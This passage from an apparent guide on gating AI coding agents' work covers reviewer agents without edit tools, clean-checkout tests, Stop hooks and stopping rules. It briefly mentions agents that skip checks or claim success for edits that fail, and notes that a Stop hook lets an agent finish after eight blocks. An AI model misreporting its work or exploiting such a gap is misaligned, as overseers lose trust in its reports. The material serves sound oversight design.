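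The reviewer shouldn't be able to edit the work, because if it repairs a problem, it becomes an author whose repair nobody has checked. Sumner separated the roles, but the trouble with git shows that agents sharing a workspace can accidentally damage each other's work, and restricting what an agent can do is more reliable than telling it what not to do. In Claude Code, developers can leave the editing tools out of a helper agent's list of allowed tools. A reviewer that can run commands can still change files, so it should work in a copy that the harness deletes afterwards. It can then run any test without affecting the real work.

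The harness should also run the final checks in a *clean checkout*, a new copy of the saved code in a fresh environment. Tests that pass in the author agent's workspace can fail elsewhere because they may depend on a file the agent didn't save to the project or a package it installed by hand.

Claude Code's built-in review returns its findings to the session that wrote the code, while Sumner had a separate agent make the repairs. The original session has a record of which approaches have already failed, but a separate agent may abandon a bad design more readily. Sumner didn't compare the two arrangements. In either case, the harness should keep the full list of findings, so that none is dropped without an explanation, and rerun the compiler and tests after each repair.

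Anthropic's guide to Claude Code describes four ways to set up a completion gate.

| Option | What decides whether the work is finished | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a check in the prompt | The author agent, after it runs the check and reads the result | The agent may skip the check or misread the result |
| Set a goal for the session with the /goal command | A separate evaluator, after every turn | If the agent stalls, the run eventually stops with the goal unmet |
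| Add a Stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to finish | The script's result | Claude Code lets the agent finish after the script has blocked it eight times in a row |
| Have a fresh model try to refute the result | The fresh model's judgement | It may miss faults or object to sound work |

These options work best together. For the agent that tried to lift the limit on search results, a Stop hook could make a clean checkout, start the service and the page, and run a search that should return more than 100 results. The agent's edit would fail that test, whatever the agent claimed in its closing message. A reviewer with the user's request and the changes could then look for problems the script doesn't cover, such as a page that takes a minute to load 20,000 results. The guide also advises asking the agent for evidence, such as the command it ran and the output, because a person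 can read this faster than they can repeat the check.

Every gate needs a *stopping rule*, because a check may be impossible to pass and a reviewer told to find faults can usually find another one. The limit of eight blocks prevents an endless loop, but it also lets a session end with its check still failing. A harness that treats every ended session as finished would accept the failed work. The harness should instead record whether the session passed the check or reached the limit, and send the work to a person if it reached the limit.

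A reasonable rule is to continue reviewing only while an open finding is supported by evidence and affects correctness or a stated requirement. A limit of two rounds would fit Zhang and colleagues' results, in which later rounds added little.

Sumner also required more checks to release the code than to merge it. A full pass on six platforms was enough to merge it, but he wasn't yet confident enough to release it. Before the stable release, the team did 11 rounds of security review with Anthropic's tools, added the fuzzing and let people try preview builds. A team can do the same with an agent's work on a smaller scale by letting a few users try a change while it is still easy to undo.
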